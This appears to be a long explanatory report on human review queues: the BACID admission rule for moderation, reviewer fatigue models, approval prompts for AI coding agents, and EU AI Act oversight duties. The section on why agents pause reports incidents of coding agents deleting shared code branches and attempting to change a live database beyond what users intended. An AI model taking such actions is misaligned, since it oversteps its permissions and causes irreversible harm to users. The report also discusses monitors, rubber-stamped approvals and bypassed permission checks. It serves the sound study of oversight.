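Lykouris and Weng's rule, BACID (Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay), sorts posts into types, such as short comments from new accounts. It first keeps or removes each post, whichever has the lower expected loss for that type. It then decides whether to put the post in the review queue, and finally which waiting post the next free reviewer gets.

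Let *c* be the harm that a post does in each period while it is visible, with a negative value for a post that people benefit from seeing. The software knows only the type *k* and how *c* varies within it. The expected loss per period from the better of the two automatic decisions is

$$r_k=\min\big(\mathbb{E}_k[\max(c,0)],\ \mathbb{E}_k[\max(-c,0)]\big)$$

The first term is the cost of keeping such posts and the second the cost of removing them. If people go on viewing the post for a lifetime of ℓ periods, leaving the decision to the software loses *r* times ℓ in total. BACID sends the post to review when

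$$\beta\, r_k\,\ell_k \ \ge\ Q_k$$

where *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β converts losses into places in the queue. In the paper's analysis it equals one divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime.

An invented platform has four types of post, periods of one minute and a longest post lifetime of 2,500 minutes (about 42 hours), which makes β 0.01. Thirty percent of the comments of one type are harmful. A harmful comment causes a loss of 1 for each minute it is up, and a harmless one causes a loss of 1 for each minute it is down. The expected loss per comment is 0.3 a minute if the software keeps these comments and 0.7 if it removes them, so it keeps them. Over 2,500 minutes the expected loss is 750 per comment, and multiplying by β gives 7.5.

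If a new comment arrives when three of its type are waiting, it joins the queue, because 7.5 is more than 3. If a reviewer reaches it after 40 minutes, the expected loss is 12 instead of 750. If eight are waiting, the comment stays up without review and the platform accepts the expected loss of 750. Once the queue drops to seven, the next comment of that type joins it.

With eight comments waiting, the reviewers already have enough to do, so it makes sense to refuse the ninth, even though at ten minutes per review it would have waited 90 minutes and lost only 27 units. When posts keep arriving faster than people can check them, a queue of 80 leads to about the same number of reviews as a queue of eight, but each happens roughly ten times later. The queue length therefore plays the same role as the value of a review slot in the bank example, and here each waiting comment raises the threshold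 for review by 100 units of expected loss.

The next free reviewer gets the oldest post from the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed. For example, eight comments that take 10 minutes each come before ten videos that take 20 minutes each.

BACID also differs from two thresholds in how it picks posts for review. Suppose 10% of the posts of another type do harm of 5 a minute and the rest are harmless. The type's average harm is −0.4 a minute, the same as for the comments, so a rule that uses only the average treats the two alike. But keeping posts of this type loses 0.5 a minute on average, compared with 0.3 for the comments, so reviewing one is worth two-thirds more.

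### Choosing the length of the queue

A short queue can run empty during a lull and leave reviewers idle, while a long one makes every post wait. Lykouris and Weng analyse this trade-off for a single type of post when arrivals exactly match reviewer capacity, with one post and one possible review every two periods on average. A wrong decision costs 1 per period for ℓ periods. If the platform stops admitting posts once Θ are waiting (with Θ below ℓ), the average loss per period is at least

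$$\frac{\ell}{4\Theta+2}+\frac{\Theta(\Theta-1)}{4\Theta+2}$$

The first part comes from posts that the platform turns away, and the second comes from posts that wait. With a lifetime of 400 periods, the formula gives these values.

| Longest queue allowed | Loss from posts turned away | Loss from waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no review) | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 5 | 18.2 | 0.9 | 19.1 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 9.5 |
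| 80 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 20.9 |

The best limit is close to the square root of a post's lifetime. If the lifetime quadruples, the best limit doubles to about 40 and the loss roughly doubles to 19.5, while the loss without review quadruples to 800.

The guarantee for BACID has the same form. Its average loss exceeds that of a benchmark with the same reviewers by an amount that grows with the square root of the longest lifetime. For a policy that reviews nothing, or one that sends everything to review, the excess can grow in proportion to the lifetime. The guarantee limits only this excess, not the total loss. When posts arrive twice as fast as people can review them, half go without review under any rule, and the loss on those still grows in proportion to their lifetime.

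The guarantee also weakens as the benchmark gets better at smoothing out busy periods. Lykouris and Weng let the benchmark shift work freely within a window of time, and the bound on the excess grows in proportion to the window. On the invented platform, an eight-hour window gives a bound of about 48,000 a minute, ignoring constant factors. But a platform that gets one post a minute and reviews none loses at most 2,500 a minute if the loss from a wrong decision is set at 1. For swings in staffing between day and night, the theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing, and the evidence for the rule comes from simulations.

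The main simulation ran for 500,000 periods with two types of post. Posts arrived at a rate of 0.6 per period, and reviewers could handle 0.45 per period for 4,000 periods, then only 0.1 for the next 1,000, in a repeating cycle. With a post lifetime of 500 periods, a policy that sent everything to review in order of arrival would have about 225 posts waiting after 1,500 periods. From then on, reviewers would be constantly busy but would prevent no harm, because they would reach each post after people had stopped viewing it.

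Measured against the weakest benchmark, which cannot carry work over from one period to the next, BACID's excess loss stayed close to zero for lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods. The excess loss of the five competing policies generally grew in proportion to the lifetime. None of the five took the queue into account, although one adjusted its admissions to arrivals and staffing. The simulation did not include a ranked pool like Meta's, whose effective cut-off also rises when reviewers are few, so it does not show whether BACID would improve on one.

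The two differ partly in what happens to a post that nobody reviews. If it stays up, reviewers should look first at the posts most likely to be harmful. BACID removes those posts automatically and sends reviewers the ones that could be either harmful or harmless.

### Labels from reviewed posts

BACID requires an estimate of how harmful each type of post is, which a platform gets mainly from reviewers' decisions. Posts that nobody reviews get no label. A platform that reviews 50 posts a day of a new type has 100 labels after two days. If a surge cuts that to five a day, collecting 100 labels takes 20 days, and during that time the software decides most of these posts on little evidence.

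A common remedy in machine learning is optimism, which treats an uncertain type of content as if it were as worth reviewing as the data allow. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail. In their example, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the software has not yet learned the rate for videos. People view text for much longer, so there is more to gain from reviewing it and its queue is always longer. Some videos enter the queue, but the reviewers never reach them, so the software's estimate for videos stays at its starting value of zero and it leaves all of them up.

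The learning version of the rule, OLBACID, reserves one place for an informative post. When that place is free, a post can take it if the software has not yet determined whether posts of that type are harmful on average. Reviewers handle that post before anything else. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the optimistic version reviewed no videos, whereas OLBACID soon learned that videos were mostly harmful. The first review alone has a 95% chance of moving the software's estimate in the right direction.

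Under the paper's formula, videos stop qualifying for the single place after roughly 100 of the 50,000 or so reviews that reviewers can do in the simulation. Text posts always qualify because half of them are harmful, so they keep competing for it. This matters little in the example, since reviewers should mostly be looking at text anyway, but on a platform with hundreds of undecided types, a new type might not get the place for a long time.

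Makhijani and colleagues describe a related problem in which a less important group of queues can go unreviewed because reviewers always start with the most important group. They used Facebook's simulator to test giving the less important group a fixed 40% of assignments. Strict ranking prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce, and the fixed share prevented more when there were more reviewers. A share reserved for labels would be much smaller than 40%, so it should reduce harm prevention less during a shortage.

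Learning takes longer when a type's harmfulness changes after the software has classified the type. Suppose most videos used to be harmful, and users start posting harmless ones instead. Under the paper's formula, the reserved place still opens to a video from time to time, and one harmless label is enough to keep it open to more. But the average gives old labels the same weight as new ones. After 100 labels, 95 of them harmful, the software would keep removing videos until about 90 harmless labels arrived. After 1,000 labels with the same mix, it would need about 900. The reserved place would also stay shut to videos at first, so many of these labels would have to come from the ordinary queue. Lykouris and Weng assume that each type's harmfulness stays the same and list changing harmfulness as an open problem. A platform could give old labels less weight, or review a small random sample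 of posts whose type it considers settled.

The rule is also practical only for a limited number of types, because it counts each type's waiting posts separately. With 1,000 types and three posts of each in line, it counts three posts for any one type, although 3,000 are waiting. A further version of the rule counts all posts with similar review times together. It also estimates harm from features that types share, so a label for one type helps estimate harm for similar types.

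### Reviewers who make mistakes

In the model, a reviewer always finds out exactly how harmful a post is. If reviewers on the invented platform instead got 10% of posts wrong, reviewing a comment that is 30% harmful would reduce the expected loss from 0.3 a minute to 0.1 rather than zero. This would lower the bar modestly, from 7.5 waiting comments to 5.

The change matters more for a type where only 5% of posts are harmful. BACID sends such a post to review when no more than one of its type is waiting. A reviewer with a 10% error rate would double the expected loss, mostly by removing harmless posts. A platform could correct for this by subtracting the reviewers' expected loss from the software's before applying the rule, as the bank does with its investigators' error rate. It would have to measure its reviewers' error rate for each type of post.

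Mistakes also get into the labels. Random errors in both directions slow the learning without reversing it, because a type of video that is 95% harmful still looks 86% harmful when 10% of the labels are wrong. Rubber-stamping can reverse it. If hurried reviewers passed 60% of the harmful videos without watching them, only 38% of the videos would be labeled harmful, and the software would learn to keep videos of that type and stop sending them for review.

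The model's reviewers, like the simulated fraud analysts in the DeCCaF test, never tire or hurry, so a heavy workload causes only delay. Short queues may protect people from some of the pressure to hurry. But when more posts arrive than reviewers can check, BACID keeps the reviewers busy almost all the time, which leaves little time for rest. If accuracy falls with load, the platform should plan for fewer reviews than its staff can physically complete. Makhijani and colleagues point out that reviewers' productive hours often don't match their total working hours, and that Facebook can estimate idle time from gaps in mouse and keyboard activity. A manager who treats all such gaps as spare capacity would plan for too many reviews.

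The platform should also check BACID's assumption that a post does the same harm in every minute of its life. If a post gets half of its views in the first hour, a review after one hour can prevent at most half of the harm. BACID would then overestimate how much harm a late review prevents, and the platform should keep queues shorter for posts that spread fast.

During a shift, BACID protects reviewers by leaving more posts to the software just when the software's estimates are least reliable, much as Waymo's blackout marker lets cars cross without asking. The platform can add up the expected losses on the posts it doesn't send to reviewers, and a sudden rise in that sum is a reason to call in more staff. But the sum relies on the software's own estimates of harm, so the platform also needs a random check of those posts, like the one for the bank's unreviewed payments, even when the queue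 is full.

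## AI agents that ask for approval, and models of a tiring reviewer

AI coding agents create a queue of approval requests for the programmers who use them. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write programs and run commands on the user's computer, and both can pause for approval before an action. This pause is an abstention, because the agent has chosen an action but leaves the decision to the reviewer, who always sees what it proposes. Agents ask for approval more often as they do more work.

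### Why agents pause

An agent that can run commands can do irreversible damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples from the company's incident log, including an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and one that attempted to change a live database. In each case the model took more initiative than the user intended.

Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives leaving the sandbox and using the network as examples of actions that need approval. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company wants everyday low-risk actions to run without interruption and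 higher-risk ones to stop for review. These triggers depend on the kind of action and not on the model's confidence, so they don't make an agent ask more often when a task is beyond its ability.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the company thinks many users approve requests by reflex. But careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. If 5 requests in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who read them all and refused exactly those five would approve 99.5%, only half a percentage point less than one who approved everything without looking.

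OpenAI reports that the automated reviewer in Codex, which doesn't tire, approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox in a sample of the company's own work. OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved, which probably raised the rate, but the figure is still consistent with most requests being harmless.

Claude Code users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, so they do not approve everything. Plans are easier to object to because users know what they want built, whereas the harm in a command may be hard to spot. A 3% rejection rate does not mean that users caught the dangerous requests, since they may have refused a harmless command because they preferred another one. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could mean that the agent's requests improved or that the users most likely to reject requests turned the prompts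 off.

To detect rubber-stamping, a developer could check whether users spend more time on long commands than short ones and refuse risky requests more often than routine ones. An expert could also re-read a sample of approved requests, but if only 5 in 1,000 are dangerous, the sample has to be large. Planting a few dangerous requests with known answers is more efficient and directly measures what reviewers miss.

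Many users reduce the number of prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as one that allows any Python code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Such rules raise coverage, but users set them according to their patience rather than an estimate of risk.

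Habits also change with experience. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. By about 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%, and users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, Blockchain News reports. Experienced users therefore seem to replace step-by-step approval with watching the agent and stepping in, which works only if they are watching at the right moment. Anthropic cautions in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, that part of the shift may reflect users changing a default that asks for approval of every action. People who disliked the tool may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

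### A test with planted commands

Anthropic has published one test that used planted commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. They refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's *auto mode*, in which a separate model checks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, the testers refused only 6.

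Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the closest published evidence that reviewers get worse as prompts accumulate. Tiredness could explain the drop, but not why even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. The drop may also partly reflect which testers were left, because unless the vendor chose the moment of testing at random, those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers.

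People in the test had little to lose, and a programmer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully. Anthropic also had a product to justify, since a week after publishing the results it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, the automated check missed about 9 (17%). Anthropic said the check did not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommends that users review such changes themselves.

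Auto mode goes back to asking the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A person who gets only those requests will see few prompts, and a much larger share of them should be refused. Both should help the person spot bad actions, judging by the search experiments in which people missed rare targets.

### Turan's simulation

If each answer a reviewer gives makes the next one less reliable, asking more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows this in a simulation with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups, 83 in all, as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a reviewer, which Turan calls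 escalation.

The simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

$$r(\ell)=\max\big(0.2,\ 1-0.02\cdot\max(0,\ \ell-C)\big)$$

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, half of them at the 50th review, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

| Capacity | Escalation rate with the fewest misses | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through at full escalation |
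|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer capacity of 25, escalating 64% of the actions produces 80 reviews, and about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions get through. Escalating everything produces 125 reviews, and about 47 get through. A threshold that is too high lets dangerous actions run without review, while one that is too low overloads the reviewer, who then approves more of them. When Turan left out fatigue and counted an unblocked catastrophe as 50 times worse than a needless question, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

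Turan's reviewer is an equation, though, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the equation's assumed shape. A real reviewer would also make mistakes when fresh. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, less than Turan's reviewer catches when exhausted. If real users resemble those testers, the first step should be to find out why fresh reviewers miss so much, and the exact escalation rate matters less.

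The labels are one author's judgments. Turan also had a language model label the same actions as three different reviewers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45, so the share of dangerous actions that get through depends heavily on who labels them. Turan also deliberately chose hard actions, and two-thirds of them are dangerous, surely far more than in ordinary use.

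### When a tiring reviewer changes the best threshold

In Turan's model, an extra review does no harm in itself, because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous requests they see. The harm comes from reviewing safe requests, which uses up attention before a dangerous one appears. In a smaller hypothetical case that separates these effects, an agent makes 100 requests in a session, and 10 of them, spread evenly, are dangerous. The 40 requests with the highest risk scores include 9 of the 10. The user can review all 100 requests or only those 40.

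| Reviewer | Dangerous actions let through, all 100 reviewed | Dangerous actions let through, 40 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% throughout | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Catches 90% of the first 40 reviewed, 50% after that | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Catches 66% throughout | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Catches 90%, then 50%, and sees the riskiest first | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The tiring reviewer does better with 40 requests. The reviewer who always catches 66% lets through the same 3.4 dangerous actions when reviewing everything, but does worse with a higher threshold, because the one dangerous action with a low score goes unchecked and the reviewer is no more accurate on the other nine. So if reviews cost nothing and unreviewed actions are allowed to run, low accuracy alone is no reason to send people fewer cases. The extra cases must themselves make the reviewer less accurate. A reviewer who gets worse late in the day, regardless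 of the number of requests, is like the one who always catches 66%.

Sorting the queue so that the reviewer sees the riskiest requests first also removes the problem, because the extra 60 come later and can only add catches. A bank can sort a batch of payments this way, but an agent usually needs an answer before it takes its next step.

When reviews cost money, fatigue adds a term to the bank's rule, which assumed a constant error rate. Let *h(n)* be the investigators' error rate when they do *n* reviews a day. One more review raises that rate slightly for all the others, so the bank should send a payment to review only if the machine's chance of error *p* satisfies

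$$p > h(n)+\frac{c}{L}+n\,h'(n)$$

where *h′(n)* is the rise in the error rate from one more review. As before, a review costs 6 euros (*c*), an error costs 200 (*L*), and investigators normally get 5% of cases wrong. Suppose that every review beyond 500 adds 0.02 percentage points to the error rate on all of the day's cases. The first extra review then causes about 0.1 additional errors among the other 500, or 20 euros of losses, and the cut-off jumps from 8% to 18%. On the day when 1,200 payments exceeded 8%, the constant-accuracy rule asked for 700 extra reviews. With fatigue, the bank should stop after roughly 60, if the chance of error falls fairly evenly from one payment to the next.

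On an ordinary day only 400 payments exceed 8%, so the team never reaches the point where its accuracy starts to fall, and the best cut-off stays at 8%. At a bank with exactly 500 review places, the investigators' accuracy doesn't affect the 22% cut-off either, because an error rate of 10% instead of 5% would raise losses without changing which payments deserve a review.

### FALCON

A fixed threshold treats the first case of a shift and the hundredth alike. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present FALCON, a learning-to-defer method that takes into account how many cases the person has already had. Their simulated person warms up before tiring:

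$$w(\rho)=\begin{cases} w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\hat\rho\,T}\right)^{2} & \rho\le\hat\rho\,T\\[2ex] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{\,k(\rho-\bar\rho\,T)}} & \rho>\hat\rho\,T\end{cases}$$

In this formula, *w* is the chance of a correct answer, ρ is the number of cases the person has decided, and *T* is the length of the session. Accuracy rises from *w*₀ to its peak after a fraction ρ̂ of the session, then falls towards *w*_base. The midpoint of the fall is at a fraction ρ̄, and *k* sets its steepness. In one of the paper's examples, applied to a session of 100 cases, the person starts at 90% accuracy, peaks after 5 cases, is down to 85% after 37 or 38, and is at about 73% after 60.

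At each step, the system receives the new case and ρ, the number of cases the person has handled so far in the session. Zhang and colleagues train the system by trial and error over whole sessions and reward it for every correct decision, so it can learn that handing over an easy case now makes the person less accurate on a hard one later. The count returns to zero at the start of each session, as if the person had rested.

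An operator also sets an upper and a lower limit on the share of cases that go to the person. To get coverage of about 40%, for example, Zhang and colleagues use limits of 55% and 65%. If the average share strays outside the limits during training, a penalty grows until the share returns. This keeps the system from sending the person too many cases or too few. But nothing enforces the limits after training, so if unfamiliar cases led the system to hand over more, a separate cap would have to protect the reviewer.

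Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that assume a constant reviewer, using a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They trained each method on the reviewer pattern in question. The scores below are accuracies averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Simulated reviewer | FALCON | Best of the four other methods | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 79.6 | 78.8 | 0.8 |
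| Tires gradually | 76.9 | 73.1 | 3.8 |
| Falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps | 72.4 | 67.4 | 5.0 |

The gain is small when the reviewer barely tires, as expected from the calculation above. Fatigue may not explain the whole gain in the other rows. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained the methods on a broad mix of reviewers, FALCON still led by 2.5 points with the reviewer who barely tires, so some of its advantage probably comes from other parts of its design. With that broad training, its lead was 3.0 points on the photographs and between 0.9 and 1.5 on three other image collections, including slides of colon tissue.

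The people in these tests are also simulated. For one test, Zhang and colleagues took the decline in performance from a 1997 study of breast X-ray readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but they generated the answers by computer. Their simulated person is as likely to get an easy picture wrong as a hard one, whereas Bondi's volunteers did much worse on the pictures that the system handed over. The simulation treats every case as equally tiring and includes no breaks. It also ignores speed, so 100 cases in an hour tire the simulated person as much as 100 in a day, and the simulation would not capture the time pressure of a surge.

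### A doubled load on code reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents a sharp rise in real workloads at a software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 *pull requests* from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. By the end of that period, the company produced 3.1 times as many as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many people reviewing, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

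The company avoided a queue of that size by sending more of the work to automated reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have spread a fixed amount of attention over more cases, though a reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment.

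The share of the company's pull requests that reverse an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers did not open bug fixes unusually often after AI-written changes. Both should have increased if reviewers had simply become overloaded and let more faulty code through. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than the same author's other work of similar size, and drew about 9% more human comments. Reviewers would have finished sooner and commented less if they had been approving changes without checking them properly.

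He and colleagues do not conclude that quality held up. If the total triples while the share of reversals stays flat, the number of reversals also triples, and counting reversals misses security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may have caught problems in code that people no longer looked at. Human review may also never have prevented many reversals, since about half of the pull requests already got a silent approval before the load rose. This is a single company with unlimited AI budgets, but its figures are evidence against the idea that doubling the load must quickly produce visible failures.

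Elsewhere the decline in human review is less uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations. The typical share of pull requests with a human review was 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% counting only projects active throughout. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests were completed faster on average than people's, possibly because many were small. Those of four of the five agents still drew more comments, possibly because reviewers examined them closely.

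Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research in which patent examiners who got fewer hours per application after a promotion searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents of lower average validity.

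## What EU law requires of the human fallback

The EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, but its oversight rules do not limit how many cases one person has to review or how long a case may wait. The relevant duties are in Article 14 on human oversight, Article 15 on robustness and Article 26 on the organisations that use the systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds a separate test of whether a person really took part in a decision.

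### Which systems, and from when

The three articles cover only high-risk systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that the European Commission estimated these at 5–15% of the AI systems on the EU market. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, or if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes education, asylum and credit scoring. A program that reads breast X-rays would normally qualify as a medical product. Annex III exempts the detection of financial fraud, so the bank in the earlier example would not have these duties for its fraud model. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules, so the three articles would not apply directly to a robotaxi.

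Providers of Annex III systems can also exempt themselves if they judge that a system poses no significant risk, for example because it does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make people follow a system that was only meant to support them. A provider that overlooks this bias escapes Article 14, which is meant to address it.

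The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Its preamble gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the changes. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, also covers the delay.

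### Who owes which duty

The Act divides the work between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The first two rows of the table come from the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text that includes the July amendments.

| Provision | Who owes it | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1) and (3) | Provider | Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with measures that fit its risks, autonomy and context |
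| Article 14(4) | Provider | Enable overseers to notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system in a safe state |
| Article 15(4) | Mainly the provider | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, possibly with backup or fail-safe plans |
| Article 26(1) and (2) | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support |
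| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, and report and suspend it if it may present a risk |

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties as they stood before the amendments. The amended article opens with the same duties, according to the copy in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

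The July amendments relaxed a related duty. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding. The training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems is separate, so if a bank hires emergency staff in 2028 to clear a queue of credit applications, those reviewers will still need training.

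### A rise in abstentions

Suppose the invented system with 10,000 cases a day is high-risk, and a shift in the data again sends its team more than twice as many cases as it can review. The wording of Articles 14, 15 and 26 does not require anyone to show beforehand that the team could review them all. The provider may know how the abstention rate responds to such a shift but not how many reviewers the deployer employs. The deployer knows its staff numbers but has no express duty to compare them with a possible surge in cases.

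The one number in Article 14 applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must separately confirm each identification before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum. The rule protects against one person's mistake, but it means that 300 identifications a day need 600 checks. The Act has no counterpart to California's 30-second limit for answering emergency officials.

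The word "effectively" in Article 14 can still be read to imply a duty to plan for surges. The article requires effective oversight for the whole period of use, including when conditions change. The measures must also suit the context of use, which in many settings foreseeably includes surges. A provider whose own tests show that a new scanner triples abstentions would struggle to defend an oversight plan that works only with the old one. The "necessary support" that Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers could include enough time and enough colleagues.

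Article 26(3) leaves a deployer free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures, but the deployer must still carry them out. If the instructions require a review of every abstention within an hour, the deployer can choose between overtime, a second team and a higher-capacity contractor, but it must meet the deadline.

The provider's instructions are the most direct way to turn reviewer capacity into a binding requirement. They could state the abstention rates measured under several kinds of distribution shift and the number of reviewers each would require. Article 13 requires instructions to describe the oversight measures and the computing resources the system needs, but it does not mention the number of people. A provider might still include a staffing figure to protect itself if a customer employs too few reviewers, or it might leave the figure out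 because buyers would see what the system really costs to run.

The argument from "effectively" seems strong for surges that a provider or deployer could foresee, but weak as a basis for any particular staffing level. No court has had to decide it, because the duties do not yet apply.

### Robustness and the stop button

Article 15's rule on robustness does not fill this gap. It allows solutions such as backup and fail-safe plans but does not require them. Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation when it detects anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries, as reproduced by DATUREX. An abstention does much the same for a single case, so a provider could present it as a fail-safe measure. Neither passage covers what happens if nobody is free to take the case.

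Robustness tests can also miss an increase in cases sent to human reviewers. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded argues in *What Article 15 actually asks for* that accuracy on held-out data is no evidence of robustness, because such data share the training data's collection process and assumptions. For an abstaining system, even a test on shifted data can mislead if it measures only errors. The hate-speech detector tested on translated posts missed less hate speech in Tamil than in English, but it sent far more posts to human reviewers. A robustness report would have to include coverage to reveal this.

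The Act's strongest remedies can increase the reviewers' work. If an overseer presses the stop button, or the deployer suspends the hypothetical system because it may present a risk, the system stops deciding cases. All 10,000 cases then need a human reviewer, and each day of suspension creates 20 days' work for the team unless the cases can wait for the system to return. When Michigan's hospitals paused their sepsis alerts, the pause did not create this problem because nurses went on treating patients as before and had fewer alerts to answer.

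Stopping the system is also safe only if its cases can safely wait. A payment can usually wait overnight, but a patient with breathing trouble can't. A deployer could prepare a backup that needs few people, such as fixed rules for the simplest cases, and test it in advance. Article 15 can be read as allowing this, and a prudent deployer would do it without waiting for a court to decide whether the Act requires it.

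### Awareness of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. It requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output. They see two main difficulties. A breach is hard to prove because awareness is a state of mind, and the provider owes the duty although the deployer controls many causes of the bias, including workload, the working environment and training.

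Courts establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases, but a single mistaken approval rarely shows bias, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Re-running the decisions as an experiment afterwards would be slow and expensive. An investigator also needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider counts a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the best group's rate. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer may still reasonably judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not rely on that threshold, so whether approving this shortlist was a mistake is open to dispute.

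For now, they expect proof to depend on psychology experts who examine the conditions of oversight. These experts could check what reviewers had been told about the bias and look for lapses of attention using the time stamps on decisions. The invented team's logs would show whether the time per case had dropped sharply on the day of the surge. Such a drop would be good evidence about the conditions, though it would not prove that any one decision was wrong.

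Awareness of automation bias may also be the wrong target. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that spreading the work over more people can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. Jabbour's clinicians missed more needed treatments when the AI abstained than when they worked without AI, although they had confirmed beforehand what a withheld score means. The provision also covers only reliance on the system's *output*. To apply it to a reviewer who takes a missing score for an all-clear, a lawyer would first have to argue that an abstention is an output.

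The provision can reasonably be defended because it requires the provider to *enable* awareness, which an inspector can check from the screen design, the instructions and the training material. Laux and Ruschemeier reject a version of this defence that would excuse the provider from checking whether its measures work, because Article 14 demands effective oversight. A provider can do this by testing how often a group of reviewers catches errors planted in the system's output. That rate is much easier to prove than what the reviewers know. The open wording also suits a law that covers both insulin pumps and hiring, since a fixed list of measures would fit one of them badly and might soon be out of date.

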